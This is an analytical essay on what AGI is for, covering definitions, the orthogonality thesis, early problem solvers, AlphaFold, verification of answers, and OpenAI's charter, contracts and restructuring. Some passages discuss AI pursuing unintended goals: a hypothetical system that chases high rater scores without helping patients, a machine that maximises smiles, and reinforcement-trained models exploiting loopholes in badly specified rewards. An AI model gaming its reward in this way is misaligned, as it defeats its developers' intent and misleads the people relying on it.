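# What artificial general intelligence is for: competing statements of purpose and what each requires

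## What a statement of purpose for AGI says and what it leaves open

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do the range of cognitive work people do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek have said they intend to build it, according to *AGI*, a short survey of definitions by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. But people who want to build AGI want different things from it. Some want cures and cheap energy. Others want a machine that can take over most paid work, an adviser for hard decisions, or a guard against hostile machines, and a few want a successor to humanity. A statement of purpose is a published claim about what AGI is for.

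Different purposes for AGI require different systems. A system built to give advice can wait for a question, but one built to guard against threats may act too late if it waits for permission. So two people can both want AGI and disagree about nearly every design decision. Their disagreement concerns autonomy (how much a system may do without a person approving each step), alignment (making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend), and how capable the system must be. Some purposes need only human-level ability, while others need superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field.

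### Definitions with uses built into them

The term "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to 1997, when Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft conference paper about future arms races. He meant machines that match or exceed the brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason from it, and that could replace a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His definition does not require consciousness or any other ability that the job does not need. He cared about whether a machine could replace a person, and his examples range from managing a mine to planning a battle.

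Gubrud based his definition of AGI on the uses he feared, especially in war. He argued that people limit weapons production because they get tired, go home, make mistakes and resist futile wars, and that a fully automated war machine would have none of these limits. He wanted arms control and, eventually, an integrated system of international security.

The researchers who made the term popular had something else in mind. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested it when Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a book title. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's article only some years later. Wang (2007) explains in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction to the field, that for many in that group the added "G" marked a return to AI's original ambition of building a thinking machine, after decades of special-purpose programs.

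Later definitions of AGI were suited to later uses. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which makes paid work the standard. METR also lists cruder tests that measure economic results rather than what a machine can do: $100 billion in profits, which a press report attributed to Microsoft and OpenAI, and 10% growth in world output, which METR traces to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

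Researchers at Google DeepMind grade general systems by comparing them with skilled adults. On their scale, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises, a system is "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a single standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with the test batteries that psychologists use on people and reports a score from 0 to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

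*Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls the companies' definitions political instruments. It is hard to deny that the profit test is one, but the label seems less fair to a percentile scale, which anyone can apply to a rival's system.

The same system can qualify as AGI under one definition and not under another. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current generative systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, the claim held only under those based on task performance. It failed under those based on a scale of capabilities, a psychometric profile, or efficiency in learning new skills. Under economic definitions it was undecided, because there was too little evidence on how much labour the systems replace. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using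 sources from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts are one person's reading of systems that newer ones have since overtaken. Even if the verdicts changed, the definitions would still measure different quantities.

The distinction between AGI and superintelligence is also unclear. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a US military journal, treats the two terms as synonyms. One of the sample definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires AGI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. DeepMind's scale puts such a machine at the top level, several levels above the first systems that count as AGI. An argument about what "AGI" will do for the world may therefore be about either kind of machine.

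### Definition, purpose and the machine's own goals

A definition of AGI establishes what would count as having it. Its purpose is the reason the people who build or pay for the system want it. The machine's own goals, if it has any, are separate from this purpose. Armstrong's informal test in *General Purpose Intelligence* is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By this test, if a machine ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals.

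Suppose a laboratory defines AGI as a full score on the psychologists' tests and wants to use it to cure Alzheimer's disease. Its engineers train a system by rewarding answers that human raters like. The system could get a full score, and so meet the laboratory's definition of AGI, but pursue only high ratings and help no patients.

Writers easily confuse what AGI is, what it is for, and what goals the machine itself has. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to definitions modelled on people because mimicking humans is "far too limited a goal" for AI, which treats a definition as though it were an aim. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes among the common definitions a system that formulates and pursues complex goals by itself, which makes the machine's goals part of the definition. Most definitions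 leave them out. AGI is usually a claim about capability, as *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) points out, and a capability claim is compatible with any goal. Wang separates the question of what AGI is from the question of whether anyone should build it. That seems right, since a person can fully accept the psychologists' definition and still oppose building AGI.

### Why a good purpose does not pass to the machine

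The orthogonality thesis is the main argument against relying on a highly intelligent machine, built for a good purpose, to understand that purpose and adopt it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) states the thesis as a claim about possible agents. Their intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake.

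Much of Bostrom's argument follows from his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A planner predicts where each available action would lead, ranks the outcomes by some standard and takes the action that ranks best. It can predict and search in the same way under a different standard. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another that calculates digits of pi forever. He adds that goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than human values.

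Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. He therefore defends a narrower claim, which excludes goals of crippling complexity and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. Nobody can build AIXI, because it is not computable. He then imagines a super-agent of this kind trying to design a machine that could exist in the real world and would serve the super-agent's goal. Anyone who denies the thesis must hold that for some goal this attempt would fail, and that a human society with a million years and vast resources would fail too. Armstrong considers this an extraordinarily strong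 position, and it is hard to disagree. He does not say he has proved the narrower claim for machines that people could actually build.

The thesis concerns which combinations are possible and doesn't make a bad goal likely, since designers will aim at a small part of that space. Armstrong says that for designers it is mainly a warning. Bostrom expects a machine to pursue the goal its designers set if they can engineer its goals reliably, but he notes that doing so may be hard even for people who know how to produce the intelligence. Designers can also install a goal exactly and then find that they asked for the wrong thing. Heylighen (2026) retells an example in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a machine told to maximise human happiness measures happiness by smiles and fills the universe with tiny smiling faces.

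Heylighen nevertheless thinks the thesis does not apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model composes an answer by choosing probable next words, using probabilities learned from texts whose authors mostly wrote what their readers would find acceptable. It therefore learned values along with knowledge. Asked for a plan to maximise paperclip production, it will not suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. Heylighen also doubts that any machine could work by ranking all outcomes against one standard. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible forms, which is far too many to evaluate. Learned values narrow the search to a few sensible options.

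This is a good objection to the picture of a planner with a detachable goal, and it suggests that the paperclip machine is a poor guide to chatbots, but it does not show that a developer's purpose carries over to the model. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, and Heylighen himself describes how systems trained this way exploit loopholes in a badly specified reward. Besides, a model absorbs from text the values of the people who wrote it, so two companies with opposite purposes could train on the same library and would get the same values from it.

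The hope could also come true if there are moral facts, because a very intelligent machine might discover them and act on them. According to *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), this requires that there are moral facts, that moral judgements can be true, and that grasping a moral truth is enough to motivate whoever grasps it. Philosophers dispute all three. Bostrom argues that even if they hold for fully rational agents, a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty the moral facts require. *Against Coercion* (2026) takes the possibility more seriously and concludes that the machine would follow the objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to. On this view too, the builder's purpose has no special influence on the machine and would survive only if it happened to be morally right.

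### Five questions to ask of any purpose

A builder who announces a purpose for AGI still leaves much undecided. Five questions cover most of it: what the system must be able to do, how much it may do on its own, who it answers to, when the purpose is achieved, and how people would recognize failure.

A neighbour who agrees to look after someone's tomato plants for two weeks must be able to water them and recognise blight. She may water them as she sees fit, but should phone the owner before digging one up. She answers to the owner, which matters if the owner's brother asks for a bag of tomatoes. The job ends when the owner comes home. Underwatering shows within days, but overwatering rots the roots out of sight, and the damage may be discovered only after the owner has thanked her. If the purpose were instead to "make the garden as good as it can be", she would need skill in garden design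 and permission to dig and spend money, somebody would have to settle disagreements about taste, and the job would never end.

Purposes for AGI often resemble the second request. They are weakest on the stopping point, the condition under which the purpose no longer requires more capability. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time". He doubted that people would agree even on the year it arrived. If he is right, a builder cannot use "until we have AGI" to decide when to stop.

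The published purposes differ on all five counts. Some people want AGI to solve problems that have defeated human researchers, in medicine and energy for example. Surpassing human performance is a separate purpose, best known from the wording of OpenAI's Charter. A more modest proposal is that AGI should help people make decisions but leave the final choice to them. Others want a friendly AI that can defend humanity against an unfriendly one. These are Yudkowsky's terms for powerful AI whose goals are or are not compatible with human welfare. Another group sees AGI as the means to a technological singularity, a predicted break in history after machines exceed human intelligence, beyond which forecasts fail. The most sweeping purpose is to transform the noosphere, the sphere of thought around the Earth, and create a successor to humanity. Some critics think AGI should not be a goal at all.

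One organisation may hold several of these purposes at once, and a single document often states several. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with human cognition, lists three hopes in one sentence: faster scientific discovery, higher productivity and help with humanity's most pressing problems. A system could raise productivity for years without making progress on the pressing problems, so a builder with all three hopes needs a separate set of answers for each.

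## Solving problems that people cannot solve

The hope that one machine could solve every kind of problem is about as old as AI research. In 1957 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw, at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote a program called the General Problem Solver (GPS). *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) set out the design. The textbook chapter *GPS* (Norvig, 1992) calls their vision of a single program that could solve any suitably described problem "grandiose".

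Around the same time, Simon predicted in a speech that machines would soon handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, takes this as an early definition of general intelligence. A machine that met this definition would match people but wouldn't necessarily solve problems they had failed to solve. The hope that machines would solve those problems too came to depend on whether a general method could also be powerful.

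### How the General Problem Solver worked

The General Problem Solver used means-ends analysis. It compared the present state of a problem with the goal, picked the most important difference, and looked up an action that reduced differences of that type. If something prevented the action, removing the obstacle became a new goal, and the program started again on that smaller problem.

The Tower of Hanoi is one of the puzzles GPS could solve. Three discs (small, medium and large) sit in a stack on peg A, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to rebuild the stack on peg C. The player may move one disc at a time and may never put a disc on top of a smaller one. Means-ends analysis goes like this:

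1. The most important difference is that the large disc is on A instead of C. The other two discs sit on top of it, so the program sets itself a subgoal, which is to get them both onto B.
2. For this subgoal, the main difference is that the medium disc is on A instead of B. The small disc is in the way, so the program sets another subgoal, which is to put the small disc on C.
3. Nothing prevents that move. The program moves the small disc to C, the medium disc to B, and the small disc onto B.
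4. The large disc is now free and C is empty, so the program moves the large disc to C.
5. The medium disc is still on B, under the small one. The program moves the small disc to A, the medium disc to C, and the small disc to C.

That makes seven moves, the fewest possible. Much of this efficiency comes from the rule that larger discs matter more. Once the large disc is in place, no later step has to disturb it. But the program's users supplied that rule, along with a description of the pegs and the legal moves.

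Many problems have no such ordering. On a Rubik's cube, moving one piece into place often displaces others, so a program that always works on the biggest difference first keeps undoing its own work. It then has to search through sequences of moves, and their number grows exponentially with length. If every position allows B moves, there are B^D sequences of D moves. With ten moves to choose from and a solution 20 moves long, that is 10²⁰ sequences, and a computer that examined a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years. Means-ends analysis helps by discarding moves irrelevant to the current difference. But even if it cuts the choice from ten moves to three, searching for a solution 42 moves long would take about as long.

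The General Problem Solver (GPS) solved small formal puzzles but no real-world problems. Even writing a problem in a form the program could use was hard enough to become a research subject of its own, which *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967) took up.

Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that by 1965 researchers had noticed that the main AI programs all used heuristic search, meaning a search guided by rules of thumb. Some decided that the essence of intelligence was instead large amounts of specific knowledge. In the mid-1970s this led to expert systems, programs that hold a great deal of knowledge about one field. Two of the researchers involved declared a paradigm shift. Newell, who warns readers that he was a partisan in parts of this history, thought the field had only broadened. The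 new programs still used search, except where the problems were very easy compared with the knowledge that people had put in.

Researchers had also complained that AI programs could play chess or prove theorems but lacked common sense. For about a decade, many of them worked on toy problems such as how a monkey could reach a bunch of bananas. Meanwhile, chess programs became strong by examining about a million positions per move. The programs that did well on hard tasks in this period therefore relied on knowledge of one field or massive search in one game. This is a difficulty for the case for building a general machine to solve hard problems.

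### From one program to "everything else"

DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010, revived the ambition. Its early slogan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The argument for this order is that a laboratory studying cancer or fusion makes progress on its own problem, but a machine with general ability could help with both and would have to be built only once.

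Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google DeepMind has since described its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. This purpose is broader than the company's old slogan and much easier to satisfy. A program that drafts people's letters benefits them without solving a problem they could not solve themselves. The old slogan was immodest, but an outsider could have told whether the company had failed to achieve it.

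Elon Musk's company xAI announced in 2023 that its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. Musk wanted the machine to have this goal too. He argued that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to destroy humanity, because people are an interesting part of it. But being interesting is weak protection. Biologists find mice interesting and dissect them, and a machine might need only a few people to learn all it wanted about them. Musk's aim also doesn't specify whether people must understand the universe or only the machine. If a machine had a complete theory of physics that no person could follow, xAI could claim success even though physicists would know little more than before.

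### Legg and Hutter's measure

A company that wants to "solve intelligence" needs an account of what intelligence is. Legg already had one. He and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

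Here π is the agent, a rule that chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The set E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which Legg and Hutter measure as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit. Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's final score.

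A toy version has three environments, with complexities invented for the example. In one, a coin always lands heads and the agent earns rewards for predicting it. In another, the coin alternates between heads and tails. In the third, the agent must give the shape of a complicated molecule. The generalist predicts coins well but cannot work out the molecule's shape. The specialist can, but it never gives a valid answer about a coin.

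| Environment | K | Weight | Generalist's expected reward | Specialist's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin that always lands heads | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Coin that alternates | 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shape of a molecule | 10 | 1/1024 | 0 | 1 |

The generalist scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0 = 0.325. The specialist scores 1/1024, or about 0.001. The generalist's score is more than 300 times higher, although a chemist who needed the molecule would have no use for the generalist. A real molecule would need a program far longer than 10 bits, so its weight would be far smaller.

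Legg and Hutter could reply that E contains a vast number of environments, and that no agent could do well in most of the simple ones without being good at learning. A good learner, given enough data, would probably learn about molecules too. DeepMind's slogan depends on a similar assumption. The formula doesn't establish that assumption, because an agent can score almost nothing in the complicated environments and still keep most of its total score. The formula also can't grade a real system exactly, because no program can calculate K for every environment. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, the uncomputable model from which Armstrong's argument about machine goals starts. The measure is valuable as a precise definition of "general", but it is a poor guide to which system will cure a disease.

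### What a narrow system did, and what general ones have done since

DeepMind's best-known scientific success came from a narrow system. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, a problem biologists had worked on for about fifty years. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. For most of the proteins, its predictions were nearly as accurate as the experiments. In 2022 DeepMind and its partners released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, and in 2024 Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared in the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

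AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins, but it can't play chess or answer a letter. DeepMind had solved one of the problems in "everything else" without first solving intelligence, which is a strong point for those who propose to build only narrow systems. However, protein structure was unusually well suited to a narrow system. Biologists had spent decades collecting known structures in a public database that AlphaFold could learn from, and they had an agreed way to score predictions.

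Roitblat would call this a well-structured problem, meaning one with a definite test for a solution, a description of the possible states and a set of moves between them. Most problems that trouble people aren't like this. For example, it is unclear whether to treat climate change as a problem of removing carbon from the air or of emitting less, or whether Venice should build barriers or hope that the world cuts emissions. Roitblat argues that when AI succeeds on a poorly structured problem, it is usually because people have already given it structure. They choose the training data, the design of the model, the problem and the measure of progress, and the machine adjusts its parameters.

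One of Roitblat's examples is a 2024 study that compared a language model working alone with physicians at diagnosis. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the model's instructions, while the physicians who used the model wrote theirs in minutes. Roitblat concludes that the comparison measured the quality of the instructions. That seems too strong, since the same instructions would have been useless to a much weaker model, but he is right that some of the skill came from the people who wrote them.

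If Roitblat is right, generality matters most before anyone has put the problem into a form that a narrow system can handle. His example is a draughtboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed, and the problem is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, can cover the remaining 62. A program could try one arrangement after another, but a full board has more than 12 million. The two missing squares are the same colour, and every domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work. This argument also settles the question at once for larger boards. Roitblat thinks current models can repeat such insights from the web but can't produce one for a problem whose answer nobody knows.

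Work in mathematics makes that claim hard to defend. In 2024 two DeepMind systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and scored 28 points out of 42, the level of a silver medal. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every logical step. A year later a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, scored 35, a gold-medal result, with proofs in ordinary language. The problems were new, so the systems couldn't have copied the solutions from the web, but the people who set them already knew the answers. DeepMind's FunSearch, presented in 2023, had already found a larger solution than anyone had known to one case of the cap set problem, which asks how many points a certain kind of grid can hold with no three in a line.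 In FunSearch a language model writes short programs, and a separate program scores what they produce. Still, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring program, as Roitblat would expect.

Outside mathematics, it can be harder to tell what the machine contributed. Suppose biologists have studied an enzyme for years and share their findings with a general model, which then works out what the enzyme does. If they were already close to the answer, the model only saved them time on a problem that people could solve. That would be useful, but it would be weak evidence that general models can solve problems people can't.

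AlphaFold shows that at least one hard problem did not need a general system. These cases don't show how well a general system would do where nobody has yet assembled the data or worked out the right question.

### When intelligence is not what is missing

Even a brilliant machine may not help when the problem is a shortage of something other than intelligence. In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, a paper about what AGI would mean for poorer countries, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) point out that a system could design the best possible farming policy and achieve nothing if no ministry can carry it out. Energy, data, public trust and political authority can all be scarce. Once coordination, infrastructure and enforcement are the main constraints, extra intelligence helps less and less.

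Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives the best-known reply in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He accepts much of the objection. Economists ask how much one more unit of labour or capital would add to output if everything else stayed the same, and Amodei asks the same about intelligence. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, more pilots won't help. He lists several things that can similarly limit what more intelligence achieves. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, so experiments take time. Sometimes the data don't exist. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws and habits slow people down, and no amount of intelligence can break the laws of physics.

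He replies that most of these limits loosen with time, because intelligence can be used to find ways around them. If experiments on living animals are slow, a clever researcher may learn the same thing from cells in a dish. If data are missing, someone can invent an instrument that collects them. Better science can also make clinical trials cheaper or shorter. He therefore expects intelligence to help only modestly at first and much more later. In biology and medicine, he thinks powerful AI could bring about 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

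Amodei's evidence comes from the history of biology. He believes that much of its progress depends on a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that the same few people often make several of them. This suggests that talent is scarce, since discoveries would be spread more evenly among researchers if they depended only on money. Some discoveries were also delayed for no physical reason. Scientists had known about the bacterial sequences behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn them into a general tool for editing genes.

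This argument is reasonable, but it relies on hindsight. Because CRISPR worked, it now looks like an idea that only needed someone clever to find it. We can't tell from its history how many ideas as good as CRISPR could be found now, and Amodei's estimate depends on there being many. New drugs also still have to be tested in people, and a two-year trial can't show whether a drug prevents a disease over twenty years.

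Amodei and his critics disagree less than they seem to. He is less confident that AI can end poverty than that it can invent new technology, because economies depend so heavily on human institutions. Lechuga López and Lara cite his essay to support their own point about bottlenecks. The objection is therefore weak against the hope for mathematics, somewhat stronger against the hope for medicine, and strongest for problems like hunger, where people often know what would help and fail to do it.

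Amodei's reply also has a drawback, because it requires an autonomous system. To get around the bottlenecks, his AI has to do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing the people or robots who carry them out. A system that only answers questions would not speed up the slow parts of the work. The more a builder relies on this reply, the more autonomy the system needs, and a builder who hopes AI will automate AI research needs a system with even more.

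### Answers that people can check

To pose a problem, someone has to be able to recognise a solution, which is often much easier than finding one. Any beginner can recognise checkmate, though nobody has a method that always leads to it. The goal of having machines solve problems that people cannot depends on this difference. When a machine takes over work that people can already do, they can check it by doing some of the work themselves. They can't do that with a problem they have failed to solve, so they need a test that is easier than the problem.

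Mathematics has the best tests. The proof assistant Lean can check a formal proof regardless of where it came from, so a proof from an untrusted machine is as good as any other. This greatly reduces the need for alignment, at least for the answer itself. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, because Lean also accepts a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Proofs in ordinary prose need human readers, who are scarce. If a model produced 700 such proofs and each took an expert one week to check, a single expert would need more than 13 years.

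In other fields the tests are slower and less complete. A laboratory can compare a predicted protein shape with a measured one, but this takes months of work for each protein. A clinical trial takes years and puts volunteers at risk, and it may miss a side effect that appears ten years later. Researchers cannot try a climate policy and its alternative side by side, because there is only one Earth. Roitblat notes that people may be unable to tell whether a solution to a problem like this worked, even afterwards. When the test is this weak, people have to trust the system that gave the answer, so its alignment matters a great deal.

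Builders will therefore be tempted to work only on problems with good tests. Lechuga López and Lara worry about a similar bias in how AI will distribute credit, insurance and contracts. They expect such systems to favour what they can measure and verify over what is valuable to society. A street trader without records may be a good borrower, but the system can't confirm this, so it refuses the loan. Without the loan she produces fewer records, which makes another refusal more likely. A research programme could similarly produce thousands of new theorems but make little progress on mental illness, where it is hard even to agree on what counts as a recovery.

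A good test also lets the builder know when to stop. The biologists who wanted to know a protein's shape could stop once the prediction matched the measurement, and they did not need a more capable machine for that protein. Solving "everything else" has no such test, and neither does understanding the universe. A builder with either aim can always cite another unsolved problem as a reason for more capability.

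## Surpassing human performance: OpenAI's Charter and its revisions

Surpassing human performance is an easier goal to describe than being able to solve everything, because anyone can compare a machine with people. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the best-documented example of a developer with this goal. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and has since stated its purpose in a charter, tax filings, a contract and a series of essays, and in court.

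### The 2018 Charter

OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 gives its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The same sentence defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Strictly, benefit is the purpose, and outperforming humans only describes the systems that should bring it. But engineers can aim only at outperforming humans, because they can compare a model's work with an accountant's but can't test whether the model benefits all of humanity.

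OpenAI added that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else build safe and beneficial AGI. It also made an unusual pledge to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. The reasoning is that two laboratories in a close race both have a motive to skip safety tests, since a month of testing sets a laboratory back a month. If one withdraws, the other can run the tests without losing its lead.

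The pledge leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is value-aligned and to estimate its chances of success. It would not apply if the two were equally close to AGI, because neither would be ahead, although the race would then be at its most dangerous. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI, and a company that does so will seldom have a rival ahead of it. Even if the pledge applied, it would only require OpenAI to stop competing and help the rival, which would continue building AGI.

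### What a test of paid work selects

Economically valuable work is a narrower category than useful work. A father who looks after his own daughter earns nothing for it, while a nanny earns a wage for the same work. The word "most" is also ambiguous, because the Charter doesn't specify whether to measure work by wages or by number of workers. Suppose an economy has eight care workers who earn $30,000 each and two financial analysts who earn $200,000 each. The analysts are a fifth of the workers but earn $400,000 of the $640,000 total, or about 63%. A machine that outperforms only the analysts has therefore surpassed people at most of the work if measured by wages, but not if measured by workers. A company that needs revenue will probably start with the analysts' work.

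There is some evidence that laboratories choose skills in this way. Dwarkesh (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build training exercises in which AI models learn to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He infers that the laboratories don't expect a machine that learns on the job any time soon, because such a machine wouldn't need the exercises. But, as he partly admits, it may simply be cheaper to teach a skill once than to have the model learn it afresh for every customer. Under either explanation, the choice of Excel suggests that laboratories pick skills businesses will pay for.

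The standard set by a test based on pay can also change over time. If machines translate documents for almost nothing, the price of translation collapses and it stops being economically valuable work. The valuable work is then whatever machines still do badly, so a developer could keep improving its systems and still not meet the test. Using a fixed list of jobs and wages from a particular year would prevent this, but OpenAI's definition doesn't specify a year.

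The Charter also requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", so an assistant that doubled every worker's output would not qualify if people still had to direct it. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*, a page that was online in 2024, instead defines AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". This definition omits both autonomy and economic value, so a brilliant adviser that never acted on its own would qualify. OpenAI used both definitions, although engineers would have different goals under each.

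### The definition in the Microsoft contract

Microsoft has been OpenAI's main investor since 2019. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces a provision under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a motive to announce AGI early and Microsoft a motive to deny it, so they needed a test that neither could easily manipulate.

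In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that, under an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises the same report as also requiring the systems to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

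Using profit to define AGI makes some sense for settling a dispute between two companies, since auditors can check profits, but it is a poor definition of AGI. The same model would earn less if a competitor halved its prices, though it would be no less intelligent. At the time, OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, however good its models became in the meantime.

The companies later abandoned the idea in two steps. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced that October, an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. Then in April 2026 OpenAI announced that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the clause was no longer in effect. That seems a fair reading, and if so, the payments no longer depend on anyone's definition of AGI.

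### The mission in the tax filings

American nonprofits must describe their mission on a yearly tax form. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) notes that the tax authority can use this description to judge whether an organisation still deserves its tax exemption. Both that article and *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compare OpenAI's forms for 2016 to 2024.

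| Form for | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | OpenAI's goal is to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing a financial return. It wants to help the world build safe AI, spread the benefits widely and evenly, and share its plans openly. |
| 2018 and 2019 | The sentence about open sharing and working within a larger community disappears. |
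| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity". |
| 2021 | The mission is now to build "general-purpose artificial intelligence" that benefits humanity, where before it was only "most likely to". OpenAI will develop and deploy safe AI itself, instead of helping the world to build it. |
| 2022 and 2023 | The word "safely" appears before "benefits humanity". |
| 2024 | One sentence remains: the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. |

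Six versions mean five changes, not the six in the headline of Gioino's article. Gioino also writes that "safely" was in every earlier filing, but it appears only in her transcripts for 2022 and 2023. The older filings promised "safe" AI technology instead. The last revision removed every reference to safety, along with the freedom from the need to generate a financial return and the promise to distribute benefits evenly.

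In an article for The Conversation, Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, pointed out that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from its mission. He believes the change signals that OpenAI now ranks profits above the safety of its products. He also argues that it will be hard to hold a board accountable for safety when the mission it must uphold doesn't mention safety.

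OpenAI had explained the new wording before Ebrahim wrote, when it announced its restructuring. It said it had rephrased its mission and planned to achieve it mainly by attempting to build safe AGI and sharing the benefits. According to OpenAI, "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal" of benefiting humanity.

The Charter partly supports OpenAI here. The sentence on the 2024 form is the Charter's mission sentence without the definition of AGI, so OpenAI had been using it since 2018. In the Charter, a promise to build "safe and beneficial AGI" comes straight after it. The deletion is therefore weak evidence that the company changed its mind about safety in 2024. The Charter doesn't answer the practical objection, though, because the form omits this promise. The missing words about financial return may be more revealing. OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in late 2024, and that money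 would have turned into debt unless the company became a more conventional business.

### The restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, would still control the business. The business became a public benefit corporation, which must consider interests besides those of its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held about 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the rest.

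The Foundation appoints every director of the business and can replace any of them at any time. Ebrahim's argument that the nonprofit in effect gave up almost three-quarters of its control therefore confuses owning shares with choosing directors. His complaint about who those directors are is stronger, because when he wrote, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business and so were overseeing themselves. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee. OpenAI planned that within a year a second director would also sit only on the Foundation's board.

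The safety committee can require changes, possibly including halting a release. On safety questions, the board of the business must also disregard financial interests and consider only the mission. That would be a strong protection if the mission mentioned safety, but it doesn't, so a director could argue in good faith that a quick release benefits humanity more than a slow one.

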